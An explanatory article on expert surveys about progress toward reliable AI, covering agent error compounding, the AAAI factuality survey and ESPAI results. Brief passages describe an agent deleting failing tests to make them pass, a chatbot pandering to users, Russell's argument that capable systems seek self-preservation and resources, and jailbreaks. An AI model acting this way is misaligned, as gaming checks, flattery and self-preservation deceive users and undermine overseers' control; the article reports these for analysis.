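# What AI researchers expect about progress toward reliable AI systems

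## What "reliable" means and how researchers' expectations are collected

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers record what they expect of their field. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run the longest series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), since 2016; its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round. Most ESPAI questions about progress are about when machines will be able to perform some task. Other organisations have asked about reliability, e.g., whether AI systems will stop producing false statements, cope with unfamiliar conditions and become understandable to their users. Answers on the two subjects can differ, since what AI systems can do may improve faster than how dependably they do it.

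The questions about reliability mostly concern large language models and agents. Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of it. Agents are language models with access to tools, which let them act over many steps by editing files, querying a database or placing an order.

### Capability and reliability

A system's capability is what it can do at its best, and its reliability is how consistently it does what it should across repeated tries, varied inputs and changed conditions. A program that proves a difficult theorem in one attempt out of twenty has the capability, and that may be all a user needs if it is easy to check which proof is correct. The same success rate would be useless in a program that pays invoices, because nobody can run it twenty times and keep the best result.

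In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry to divide reliability into four dimensions, which they argue are independent of raw capability. Consistency is whether repeating a task under the same conditions produces the same outcome. Robustness is whether performance holds up when tools fail or someone rephrases the instructions. Predictability is whether the system's stated confidence matches its success rate. Safety, in their narrow use of the word, is how bad the consequences of a failure are.

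Their measure of consistency takes the success rate p for each task over repeated runs, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the result over all tasks. Consider two agents that each complete 50% of a test on average. The first always succeeds on the same half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so every p is either 1 or 0 and the agent scores 1. The second succeeds on every task half of the time, so every p is 0.5 and the agent scores 0. Their average accuracy is identical, but a user could learn which tasks to give the first agent and could only guess with the second. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so a high consistency score is no evidence that an agent is useful. Capability and reliability are independent here by definition, but they may well rise together in practice, and how far they do is an empirical question.

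Reliability also depends on what the system is supposed to do. *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), defines a reliable system as one whose outputs consistently meet a specific, well-defined set of requirements, even in new or changing environments. For a self-driving car, the requirements may be standards of speed and stability in all weather. There is no agreed list of requirements for a model that writes essays, so two people can look at the same outputs and disagree about whether the model is reliable.

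### Small error rates over long tasks

The gap between capability and reliability tends to widen as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has N steps, all of which must go right, and each goes right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of completing the task is then p^N. With 99% success per step, a 100-step task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chance falls below one half at 69 steps. To complete a 100-step task 99% of the time, a system needs a success rate per step of 0.99^(1/100), or about 99.99%, which means one error in 10,000 steps instead of one in 100.

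| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which overall success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | about 7 |
| 99% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,931 |

The last column comes from solving p^H = s for H, the length of task that a system completes with success rate s, which gives H = ln s / ln p. From this relationship, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) optimistically concludes that once accuracy per step is high, a small further gain greatly lengthens the tasks a system can complete. A rise from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps but multiplies the task length by ten.

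The same formula implies that a system with 99.9% accuracy per step completes 693-step tasks half of the time, but reaches 99% success only on tasks of about ten steps. The ratio between these two lengths is roughly 69 to 1 at every level of step accuracy. The answer to when AI will "manage" some long task may therefore be very different depending on whether "manage" means succeeding half of the time or nearly always.

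In real tasks, errors at different steps are not independent, so overall success is sometimes higher and sometimes lower than independence would predict. We can infer very little about overall success from average step accuracy alone. With an average of 99% per step over 100 steps, overall success could be as high as 99%, if all the errors fall in one run out of a hundred, or as low as zero, if every run contains exactly one error.

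One reason for dependence is that one error can lead to others. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong outputs into the record of its earlier work. They also cite a coding agent built on GPT-4, a 2023 model, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but 57.2% after a failed edit, although harder tasks may explain part of the difference.

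An agent can become much more reliable by noticing and repairing its errors, even if it makes them just as often. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses invented numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that carries an error has a 5% chance of failing beyond repair. If the agent never repairs anything, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of removing the error, about six in ten do.

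Designers can also reorganise the work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed such a task by splitting it into the smallest possible elements, so that an agent could handle one at a time. However, the paper takes the division into steps as given, and many ordinary jobs do not come with one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, treats the idea that errors compound independently from step to step as "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The alternative it describes is no better, because runs either go well or fail badly and researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

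### Factuality, robustness, explainability, trustworthiness and alignment

AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's panel on the future of AI research, defines a factual system as one that does not output false statements. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a language model presents as fact. Taken literally, the panel's definition would count a model that declined every question as perfectly factual, so a useful measure must also include how often the model answers.

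Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs are unusual, noisy or chosen by an adversary, though not all researchers count adversarial inputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes adversarial inputs such as "jailbreaks", which are prompts that lead a model to produce what its developer meant to prevent. Rabanser and colleagues count only natural variation and accidental faults. A researcher could reasonably expect fast progress on handling rephrased questions but very little on resisting determined attackers, and a question about "robustness" would not distinguish between these two expectations.

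Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how a system reached its output. AAAI describes several ways to achieve it, including replacing a complex model with a simple one that people can read and prompting a language model to explain its reasoning step by step. These methods offer different guarantees, because a written explanation can be clear without accurately describing what the model did.

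Trustworthiness is a wider standard than reliability. AAAI includes understandability, robustness and respect for human values in it, along with factuality. SCAI says trustworthiness depends on the relationship between a system and its users, and that reliability is necessary for it but not sufficient. A language model may lose its users' trust if it is biased against some group, and a self-driving car may lose it if it doesn't drive like a human.

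The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Casper and Mindermann note that the literature contains many definitions of alignment, some of them incompatible. Scientists largely do not know what coherent goals, if any, current systems have, so in practice research deals with behaviour. Systems engineering distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification meets people's needs. For example, training a chatbot to produce answers that users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions. If it does so consistently, it reliably meets its specification as written but is misaligned with what its designers wanted.

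### What would count as "solved"

Some survey questions use the word "solved". AAAI, for instance, asked researchers whether factuality and trustworthiness would soon be solved. The word may mean that a system makes no errors, fewer errors than a person doing the same work, or few enough errors for a given use.

Forecasts of when AI will be reliable depend on how "reliable" is defined. Suppose that 8% of a model's answers are false today and that this share halves every year. After two years, the model is as accurate as a person who errs 2% of the time. During the seventh year, it becomes accurate enough for a use that tolerates one error in 1,000, but its error rate never reaches zero. Researchers who agreed on all of these numbers could still disagree about whether the model will be reliable soon, later or never.

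Few engineering fields require a complete absence of errors. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's extremely strict target, which still allows one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Comparing AI systems with people requires specifying which people, e.g., a specialist with time to check sources or a hurried generalist. Whether a system is fit for use depends on the consequences of an error and who is likely to catch it. Some of AAAI's respondents objected to the terminology and suggested that work should focus on risk and mitigation rather than on "solving" factuality and trustworthiness.

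### Four kinds of survey question

On an agreement scale, respondents mark how far they agree with a statement, typically from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The format is quick and shows which way opinion leans, but it reveals little about how fast respondents expect progress to be. People who reject the claim that a problem will soon be solved may expect a solution in five years, in fifty or never, and they may differ over what "soon" means. They may also expect error rates to fall fast but still think too many errors will remain.

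In one question format, respondents estimate the probability that a milestone will be reached by a given date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), for example, asked machine-learning researchers how likely a milestone was to be "achieved and made public" within one, five and ten years. In the reverse format, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the probability of reaching the milestone to be 10%, 50% and 90%.

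Both formats show how soon respondents expect progress and how uncertain they are. Someone who gives a milestone a 10% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2080 is much less certain than someone who firmly expects it in 2050. In principle, the two formats sample the same curve, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that respondents to the first ESPAI did not treat them as equivalent.

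Survey answers can be no more precise than the milestones they refer to. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), ESPAI counts a task as "feasible" if a leading, well-funded laboratory could build a system to do it within a year. If a company could build a capability but never released it, the capability would meet this definition and fail the "made public" test. Neither standard specifies how often the system must succeed, though some milestones do.

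ESPAI's broadest milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), comes closer to a standard of reliability. It requires unaided machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a machine that failed too often would presumably not do the tasks better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) treats technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society as separate forecasting targets, and attributes some but not all of the disagreement among experts to unclear definitions.

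Repeating a question shows whether expectations change over time. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a series of monthly surveys. If the expected date of a milestone moves between rounds, opinion has changed, but this is only indirect evidence about the technology. Some LEAP questions concern whole scenarios, such as slow or rapid progress by 2030. These can be hard to interpret, and a reader of *Introducing LEAP* disputed its summary of the answers.

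In the last format, specialists rate research areas. For its *Expert Survey*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had 53 specialists rate subsets of a list of 105 reliability and security topics on importance and tractability (how open a topic is to progress). Such ratings can show where specialists would direct money and effort, but not when they expect progress. A tractable problem may still take a decade if few people work on it, and a high importance score may reflect worry as much as hope.

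### Who counts as an expert

For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues invited people who had published in the previous year at six leading AI venues, including the conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. These researchers know the methods first-hand, but as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, their expertise is in AI research, not forecasting. Many presumably work on topics that have little to do with the reliability of finished products.

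The AAAI survey went to the community around AAAI, a scientific society. Of the respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research. About a fifth were students. A 24-member panel wrote the accompanying report, so its text and the survey answers give the views of different groups.

IAPS approached safety specialists, who know the reliability problems better than the average conference author. But people tend to enter the safety field because they think its problems are serious, and some of these specialists would benefit from more funding for it.

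Staff at AI companies can have different views from academics. They may see systems months before the public does, and they have a financial and professional stake in the outcome. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics interviewed were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading AI companies.

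Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, usually without specialist training in AI. It is unclear how well a record built on short-range questions carries over to technology decades away. LEAP also mixes professions. Its experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, and it surveys members of the public for comparison. A difference between two surveys may therefore reflect who answered as much as when they answered.

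| Survey | Fieldwork | Respondents | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | 352 | Probability by a date; date for a probability; scales |
| AI Impacts, ESPAI 2022 | 2022 | 738 | As in 2016 |
| AI Impacts, ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2016 |
| AI Impacts, ESPAI 2024 | 2024 | 1,580 | As in 2016 |
| AAAI survey | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | 475 | Agreement scales; ratings of research approaches |
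| IAPS survey | Published in 2025 | 53 | Ratings of research areas |
| LEAP | Monthly, from 2025 | Varies by round | Probability by a date; scenarios |

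## The AAAI survey on factuality and trustworthiness

The AAAI survey asked more directly than any other in the table above whether researchers would soon solve the problems of reliability. AAAI reports that around 60% of those who answered doubted that problems of factuality and trustworthiness would soon be solved. The answers date from between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Only some of the 475 respondents answered the question, and AAAI published few details about it.

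### The panel and the 475 respondents

Francesca Rossi of IBM, AAAI's president from 2022 to 2025, chose the 24 researchers on the panel and chaired it. They held monthly calls between summer 2024 and spring 2025 and met in person for a day in January 2025. They divided the future of AI research into 17 topics, from reasoning to geopolitics, and wrote a chapter on each. Fifteen other specialists contributed to individual chapters.

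The panel also wanted the opinion of the wider AAAI community, so AAAI's office staff prepared and sent out a survey. AAAI does not say how staff chose the recipients or how many there were, so the share who answered is unknown. About 252 respondents (53%) were in North America, 95 in Asia and 90 in Europe. Most respondents were academics, so the survey is much weaker evidence of opinion inside the companies that build the largest models.

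Respondents chose which themes to answer. AAAI gives the share who answered for some themes, but not for agents or for ethics and safety. It reports the results for those two themes to two decimal places, which is precise enough to work out how many people answered. On agents, for example, 68.86%, 59.28% and 29.34% correspond to 115, 99 and 49 of the 167 people who answered.

| Theme | Share of the 475 who answered | Approximate number of people |
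|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Slightly over 55% | 262 |
| AI perception and reality | 36% | 171 |
| Agents | 35% (inferred) | 167 |
| Ethics and safety | 34% (inferred) | 160 |
| Embodied AI, e.g., robots | 31% | 147 |
| Factuality and trustworthiness | Not published | Unknown |
| Evaluation | Not published | Unknown |

Over 75% of respondents to the questions on factuality and trustworthiness said the topic was relevant or very relevant to their own research. They probably knew the problems better than the average AAAI member, and they may have been more worried about them.

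### The finding that about 60% doubted an early solution

AAAI reports in one sentence that most respondents, "around 60%", disagreed that "either factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved". It does not give the exact question, the answer options, the distribution of answers or the number of respondents. It is also unclear whether the sentence summarises one question about both problems or two questions with similar results.

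The word "disagreed" suggests an agreement scale, so the 60% presumably combines mild and strong disagreement in unknown proportions. The other 40% did not necessarily expect an early solution, since some may have chosen a neutral answer. On two statements in the evaluation theme, 17% and 25% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. If the neutral share was similar for factuality, only about 15% to 23% of respondents thought a solution was near.

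The number of doubters is also uncertain. If the share of respondents who chose this theme was within the range for the other themes, 147 to 262 people answered, and 60% of them is 88 to 157 people. The survey supports the claim that doubt was more common than confidence among AAAI respondents who took an interest in the subject. This is narrower than the statement in the chapter's opening summary that "most scientists are pessimistic" about a solution in the near future.

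In the same theme, about 59% of respondents agreed that trustworthiness, as researchers currently formulate it, is ill-defined. Someone who holds this view has a reason to doubt an early solution however fast they expect systems to improve, because nobody could tell when the problem was solved. If the same people answered both questions, between 19% and 59% of them both doubted an early solution and thought trustworthiness ill-defined. AAAI did not publish the actual figure, which matters a great deal for interpreting the result.

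In written comments, some respondents objected to calling a system simply trustworthy or untrustworthy, because trustworthiness depends on the field, the organisation and the user's goal. Others wanted openness about the sources of training data, or agents that could update their knowledge without becoming less reliable.

### Why language models produce false statements

Henry Kautz, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, chaired the chapter on factuality and trustworthiness. The chapter gives the panel's reasons for calling factuality "far from solved". The respondents who doubted an early solution may have had different reasons.

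Part of the difficulty is that a language model, as AAAI describes it, rebuilds a memory from distributed bits of information each time. A database, by contrast, keeps a fact in a fixed place and returns it unchanged. For example, someone might ask a model when the library in a small town opened. If the training text mentioned this library once but described thousands of others, the model may give a typical year for a library instead of the correct one, in a sentence that reads just as well.

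The panel's main measurement came from SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions with unambiguous answers that do not change over time. (OpenAI created it, although the chapter credits Google.) As of December 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. SimpleQA is hard by design, so this score does not measure how often models make false statements in ordinary use. It also does not separate wrong answers from refusals to answer, which matter much less for factuality. But it was good evidence that the models of the time could not reliably recall obscure facts.

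### Three remedies and their limits

When the panel wrote, the main remedy was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, selected set of material, such as documents from the field in which people will use it. Developers also fine-tune models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Thousands of people judge a model's answers, and the training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. AAAI calls the cost of employing so many people a major bottleneck. Researchers have looked for ways to use less human feedback, and some generate synthetic training data whose quality they can guarantee.

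Human feedback is also limited because people can reward a true answer only if they recognise it as true. Few would look up when the library opened, and those who didn't might prefer whichever answer sounded more confident.

Retrieval-augmented generation supplies facts from outside the model. A conventional search algorithm finds documents relevant to the question, and the system prompts the model to answer from them. If the search finds the town's official history, the model doesn't need to have learned anything about the library in training. But the answer then depends on the quality of the documents, and AAAI warns that a system that searches the whole web can repeat incorrect information and even satire. A model can also misread a correct document, which a better search would not prevent.

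Developers can extend this approach by giving a model access to calculators, citation indexes and formal planning systems. They can also write rules for acceptable answers and discard any output that violates them, a method that Amazon Web Services already supported when the panel wrote. These checks are dependable for errors that the rules cover. For example, a rule that the library cannot be older than the town would catch a year before the town's founding, but not a wrong year after it.

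Chain-of-thought prompting breaks a question into steps, often including some in which the model checks its tentative conclusions for hallucinations. For the library, a model might identify who paid for the building, then when that person was mayor, and use those dates to narrow down the year. This can work well if the model has learned the intermediate facts. Otherwise, the extra steps give it more chances to produce false ones, and the check relies on the same learned information that led to the error.

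In the chapter on reasoning, the panel distinguishes between plausible and sound reasoning. Sound formal reasoning guarantees a correct conclusion if the premises are correct, and engineers use it to verify hardware and software. Language models reason plausibly, without such a guarantee. The panel considers combining the two promising. Of the respondents on reasoning, 76.9% rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important, but only 37.4%, or about 98 people, thought a process needed guaranteed correctness to count as reasoning.

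The panel's evidence shows that each remedy leaves some errors, but it does not rule out that combining remedies could make errors rare. The panel also acknowledged significant progress.

Respondents supported research on all six approaches to factuality that the survey listed. New neural network architectures were rated important or very important by 73%, the highest share, and external fact-checking tools by 70%. For trustworthiness, 77% gave new architectures one of these ratings, compared with 70% for models that describe their reasoning, 61% for replacing neural networks with understandable models, and 24% for human-like personalities. The high ratings for new architectures suggest that many respondents thought existing designs were part of the problem. But researchers could also rate architectures highly because they expected the research to succeed quickly, so the ratings do not explain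 the 60%.

### Agents, evaluation, ethics and hype

The agents theme mostly concerned multi-agent systems, in which several agents work together. Of the roughly 167 people who answered, 115 saw potential for language models in collaborative problem-solving. The challenges they selected included a mismatch between a model's general knowledge and the needs of a specific system (100 people), a lack of interpretability (99) and security risks (85). In written comments, some respondents criticised the lack of theoretical guarantees. AAAI reports no question about how often agents would fail or when they would improve.

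Respondents agreed more about evaluation. Three quarters agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was impeding research progress, and only 8% disagreed. When asked for the biggest challenge in evaluation, 40% chose a lack of suitable methods, 26% chose the opacity of the systems, and 18% chose cost and time. Developers need to measure reliability to establish that a system is ready. The panel noted that test questions can leak into a model's training data, and that testing a model on its own doesn't show how people will use the finished product.

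A smaller majority, 58%, agreed that organisations would be reluctant to deploy AI systems without more compelling evaluation methods. The panel compared this with the 75% and inferred that respondents were concerned about organisations rushing AI applications into use. That is possible, but some respondents may simply have thought that research requires more rigour than many commercial uses do.

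About 120 of 160 respondents named misinformation as a pressing ethics and safety challenge, 94 named privacy and 79 named responsibility. Misinformation only partly overlaps with factuality, because people can deliberately use a reliable system to create false material. To improve safety, 119 respondents supported education, 115 supported technical research and 97 supported regulation. The panel itself described the alignment methods of the time as "extremely brittle".

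The survey asked whether the current perception of AI capabilities matched the reality of research and development. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter's chair, Massachusetts Institute of Technology roboticist Brooks, reports that 47% of those who answered disagreed and 32% strongly disagreed. Together they make up about 135 of the 171 people who answered, and 28% of the whole survey sample. Brooks warns that the people who answered this question selected themselves.

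Someone could also disagree with the statement because they thought the public underestimated AI. Brooks interprets the answers to mean that respondents thought perception was overblown, and answers to the next question support this, since 74% agreed that hype was driving AI research directions. But the theme compared perception with what AI could do at the time, so a researcher could consider the public too impressed with the systems of 2024 and still expect their errors to fall quickly.

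To counter hype, 78% of respondents supported fact-checking claims about AI, and 87% wanted to educate the public about the variety of AI techniques. Respondents also considered a public repository of predictions about AI, which the community would check regularly for accuracy. Brooks reports 59% support for it, but his breakdown, 40% agreeing and 29% strongly agreeing, adds up to 69%, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

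### Doubts about scaling and general intelligence

In the survey's best-known result, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. AGI is a hypothetical system that could learn at least as well as people do. Scaling means building larger models and training them with more data and computing power.

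Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* applied the 76% to all 475 researchers, which would be 361 people. Since respondents chose their themes, the number was probably much smaller. If participation was in the same range as for the other themes, it would be between about 112 and 199. The headline also goes further than the question, because a researcher who thinks that scaling is insufficient may still expect current models to be one component of a general system.

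The result is not a forecast about reliability. AGI is a standard of breadth, and a narrow system can be dependable, as are the logic solvers that engineers use to verify hardware. A system could also match people across all kinds of learning and still make as many mistakes as they do. In addition, the question covered only scaling. Retrieval, fact-checking tools and formal verification can all reduce errors without a larger model, so a researcher may have little faith in scaling but still expect considerable progress from these methods. Finally, a judgement that scaling is unlikely to produce AGI doesn't include a date.

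A researcher could, for instance, consistently expect false statements to become ten times rarer within three years and scaling alone never to produce AGI. Another might expect scaling to produce AGI within a decade but hallucination to persist throughout. Still, a researcher who thinks that neural networks lack something essential may doubt both that scaling will produce AGI and that factuality will be solved soon. We would need each respondent's answers to both questions to know how often the two doubts occurred together.

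*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile over directly pursuing AGI, while 23% preferred the latter. These answers show what respondents wanted the field to do, which may differ from what they expected it to achieve.

Although a majority favoured caution, the technology site TechSpot reports that 70% opposed halting work on AGI until full safety mechanisms were in place. Many respondents evidently saw safety as something to work on alongside capability rather than as a condition for continuing. TechSpot also reports that 82% favoured public ownership of AGI if private organisations developed it.

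### The follow-up discussions

AAAI later held video discussions of selected chapters, moderated by Rossi, and the website AIhub posted most of them in 2026. The speakers on factuality were Kautz, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington and Kush Varshney of IBM. Smith (2026), in *AAAI presidential panel*, says they discussed why preventing false outputs from language models "remains AI's toughest problem". They also discussed fine-tuning, retrieval, checks on outputs and simpler models, which are largely the same remedies as in the report.

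According to Smith, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati, two of the reasoning chapter's chairs, discussed guarantees and why AI models should not imitate human reasoning. In the survey, 47% of respondents on reasoning called a focus on human-level reasoning essential, and another 41.6% called it valuable. These positions are compatible because a system can match or exceed human performance by a different method. The reasoning chapter makes this point about formal systems, whose successful applications already required and displayed reasoning well beyond human ability.

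Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Kartik Talamadupula of Oracle discussed agents with Michael Wooldridge, who had co-chaired the chapter on that topic. Smith lists trust and reliability among the new questions that arise when language models give agents more flexible ways to make decisions. The agenda also included alignment and governance. Smith records that Brooks discussed perception and reality with Thomas Dietterich, Gary Marcus and Peter Stone.

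At least some of these conversations are older than their AIhub posting dates. AIhub posted the discussion of perception in January 2026, but UMBC's *AAAI webinar* (2025), a notice from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, announced it as a live event on 19 June 2025. Underline's *The Future of AI Research* (2025), a page on a platform for recorded lectures, lists the factuality discussion under 17 November 2025, eight months before AIhub posted it. The conversations are therefore weak evidence of what panel members thought in 2026, and because they involve only a few experts, they cannot show whether the share of doubters in the wider AAAI community has changed since the survey.

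## The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

In ESPAI, AI Impacts specified years in some of its questions, whereas AAAI let its respondents decide what "soon" meant. AI Impacts also repeated many questions from round to round. Respondents have said whether they expect users to know why an AI system made a choice, how hard they consider the alignment problem, and how much priority safety research should get, but they have not been asked directly when AI systems will become reliable. Researchers from the same population also forecast AI capabilities, so we can compare the two sets of expectations.

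### The four rounds

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led every round of the survey. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) names John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans as her collaborators on the first round. The 2016 and 2022 rounds contacted authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. For 2023, AI Impacts added four venues and contacted about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 answered.

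The questions have hardly changed. Before using them, the organisers asked test respondents to think aloud while answering, to learn how they understood the wording. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most recipients would not have known that the survey included questions about safety.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that most questions go to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so the survey can cover more subjects without taking longer to fill in. In 2023, that was about 139 to 1,389 people per question. If half of them chose a particular answer, the margin of error from random sampling would be about eight percentage points for the smallest group and three for the largest. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Random allocation avoids the self-selection by theme that affected the AAAI survey, but people still chose whether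 to take ESPAI.

The pool of invited researchers changed between 2022 and 2023, and much happened in AI during the fourteen months between the two rounds, including the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Either could explain a difference between the two rounds' results.

### The 2024 results

AI Impacts published the 2024 results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. AlexChalk (2025) had asked for recent surveys in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. Grace replied on 30 July 2025, at least seven months after the researchers answered the survey, that the 2024 results "should be out soon".

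The title suggests that respondents were still uncertain, saw serious safety problems and expected advanced AI sooner than respondents in some previous round did. AI Impacts' summary gives no figures on safety, explanation or pace, so we can't tell from it whether doubts about understanding and controlling AI grew as the expected dates moved closer. The summary also calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which must be a mistake, since the 2023 round had 1,198 more respondents.

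The results for individual questions below come from October 2023 and earlier, and show what researchers believed then.

### Whether users would know a system's reasons

In the 2023 question closest to explainability, respondents judged how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a particular choice. The survey defined this to mean that the system correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, whether or not the choice itself is correct.

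Suppose a bank's system refuses someone a loan and gives low income as the reason. If the system actually based its refusal on the applicant's postcode, the explanation fails the survey's test, even if the income was too low. A system that refused the loan for a bad reason but reported that reason accurately would pass.

Grace and colleagues report that most respondents thought it unlikely that users in 2028 would know the true reasons for AI systems' choices, and only 20% gave it better than even odds. This result is clearer than AAAI's finding on factuality and trustworthiness because all respondents considered the same year and the same definition.

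The question was still demanding. It concerned typical systems and users, so a respondent could answer "unlikely" while expecting specialists to trace the reasons for some choices in a laboratory. The deadline was also only about five years away. The result is good evidence that researchers in 2023 did not expect explanation to become dependable quickly, but it is little evidence of what they expected by 2035 or 2045.

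### What AI systems would be like in 2043

Another question looked twenty years ahead and asked how likely AI systems were to have various traits in 2043. Large majorities of respondents considered three of them likely or very likely:

| Trait of AI systems in 2043 | Share who considered it likely or very likely |
|---|---|
| Finding unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82% |
| Talking like a human expert on most topics | 81% |
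| Frequently behaving in ways that surprise people | 69% |

Most respondents expected expert-level conversation, and most expected systems to keep surprising people. A surprising system may still be very dependable, so the second expectation does not necessarily imply pessimism about reliability. Strong chess programs, for example, often make moves that puzzle grandmasters, and they win nearly every game against them.

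The trait of finding unexpected ways to achieve goals is ambiguous in the same way. It covers both a program that discovers an ingenious proof and a coding agent that is told to make all the tests pass and deletes the ones that fail. Respondents did not say which kind they had in mind, and many presumably expected both.

These answers suggest that most respondents did not expect people to be able to anticipate what AI systems would do. This makes checking results more important for reliability. A user who can verify a proof does not need to foresee how the system will find it, but a user who lets an agent run a business for a week may discover its unexpected method too late.

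### How important and how hard the alignment problem is

The alignment questions began with an excerpt from an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argues that the main danger of highly advanced AI is that it will be very good at pursuing an objective that does not quite match what people value. A system that optimises its objective will often push everything left out of it to an extreme. For example, a system told only to shorten a hospital's waiting list might send patients home too early. Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system will tend to protect its own existence and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

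Respondents then said whether the argument pointed to an important problem. They also said how valuable it was to work on the problem today and how hard it was, both compared with other problems in AI.

In 2016, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 5% of respondents called the problem one of the most important in the field, and 34% called it very important. Another 31% called it moderately important, 19% said it was not important, and 11% said it was not a real problem. By 2023, the share calling it one of the most important had risen to 13% and the share calling it very important to 41%, so a small majority considered it at least very important.

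Opinion on the difficulty of alignment changed more. The share of respondents who thought it harder than other problems in AI rose from a third in 2016 to 57% in 2023. In 2016, 10% considered it much harder and 23% considered it harder, while 42% thought it equally hard and about a quarter thought it easier. In 2023, 21% chose "much harder" and 36% chose "harder".

These changes are too large to be sampling error in the 2023 figures alone, but they don't necessarily mean that individual researchers changed their minds. The field grew a great deal between 2016 and 2023, and the later survey covered researchers from more publication venues. Many of the 2023 respondents would have been students or working in another field in 2016.

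Respondents were less enthusiastic about working on the problem straight away. In 2016, 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and about 8% thought it was more valuable. Grace and colleagues found that respondents in 2023 still did not generally consider it more valuable.

A researcher could consider the problem very important and unusually hard, but not especially worth working on, for different reasons. One who expects highly advanced AI in forty years may think that useful work has to wait until something like it exists. Another may think the problem is so hard that an extra year of work would achieve little. The first would presumably become more interested in the work as the expected date approached, and the second might not. The survey did not ask for reasons, so it can't show how common each view was.

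Russell's argument is also about highly advanced systems, so the answers are best understood as opinions about one long-term version of the alignment problem. A respondent could reject the argument as speculative and still worry that a present-day chatbot panders to its users, which is an alignment failure in the ordinary sense. Another could take the argument seriously but expect everyday failures to disappear soon.

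### How much priority safety research should get

ESPAI defined AI safety research broadly, as research mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. Its examples included making machine learning easier for people to interpret, formal verification of AI systems, policy research and work on long-term existential risks. Much research on reliability would fit this definition.

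Respondents rated how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it did at the time. In 2016, 12% answered "much more", 35% "more", 41% "about the same", and 11% "less" or "much less". Grace (2022) reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the share answering "more" or "much more" had reached 69%. AI Impacts reported that it was 70% in October 2023.

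| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society should give safety research more or much more priority | about 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Year by which the aggregate forecast gives HLMI a 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Support for safety research rose by about 20 percentage points while the forecast for HLMI barely changed. Then the forecast date moved 13 years closer, but support rose by only one point, which is well within sampling error. So support did not simply rise as researchers came to expect advanced AI sooner. The earlier rise must have had other causes, such as experience with deployed systems, wider discussion of the risks, or new people entering the field.

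The question asks about safety research relative to its current level, so the stable share from 2022 to 2023 does not necessarily mean that respondents wanted the same amount in both years. If funding doubled between two rounds and 70% wanted more both times, the second group would be asking for a higher total. A researcher who wanted a doubling in 2022, and got it, could reasonably have answered "about the same" in 2023.

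Support for safety research also does not reveal whether respondents expected it to succeed.

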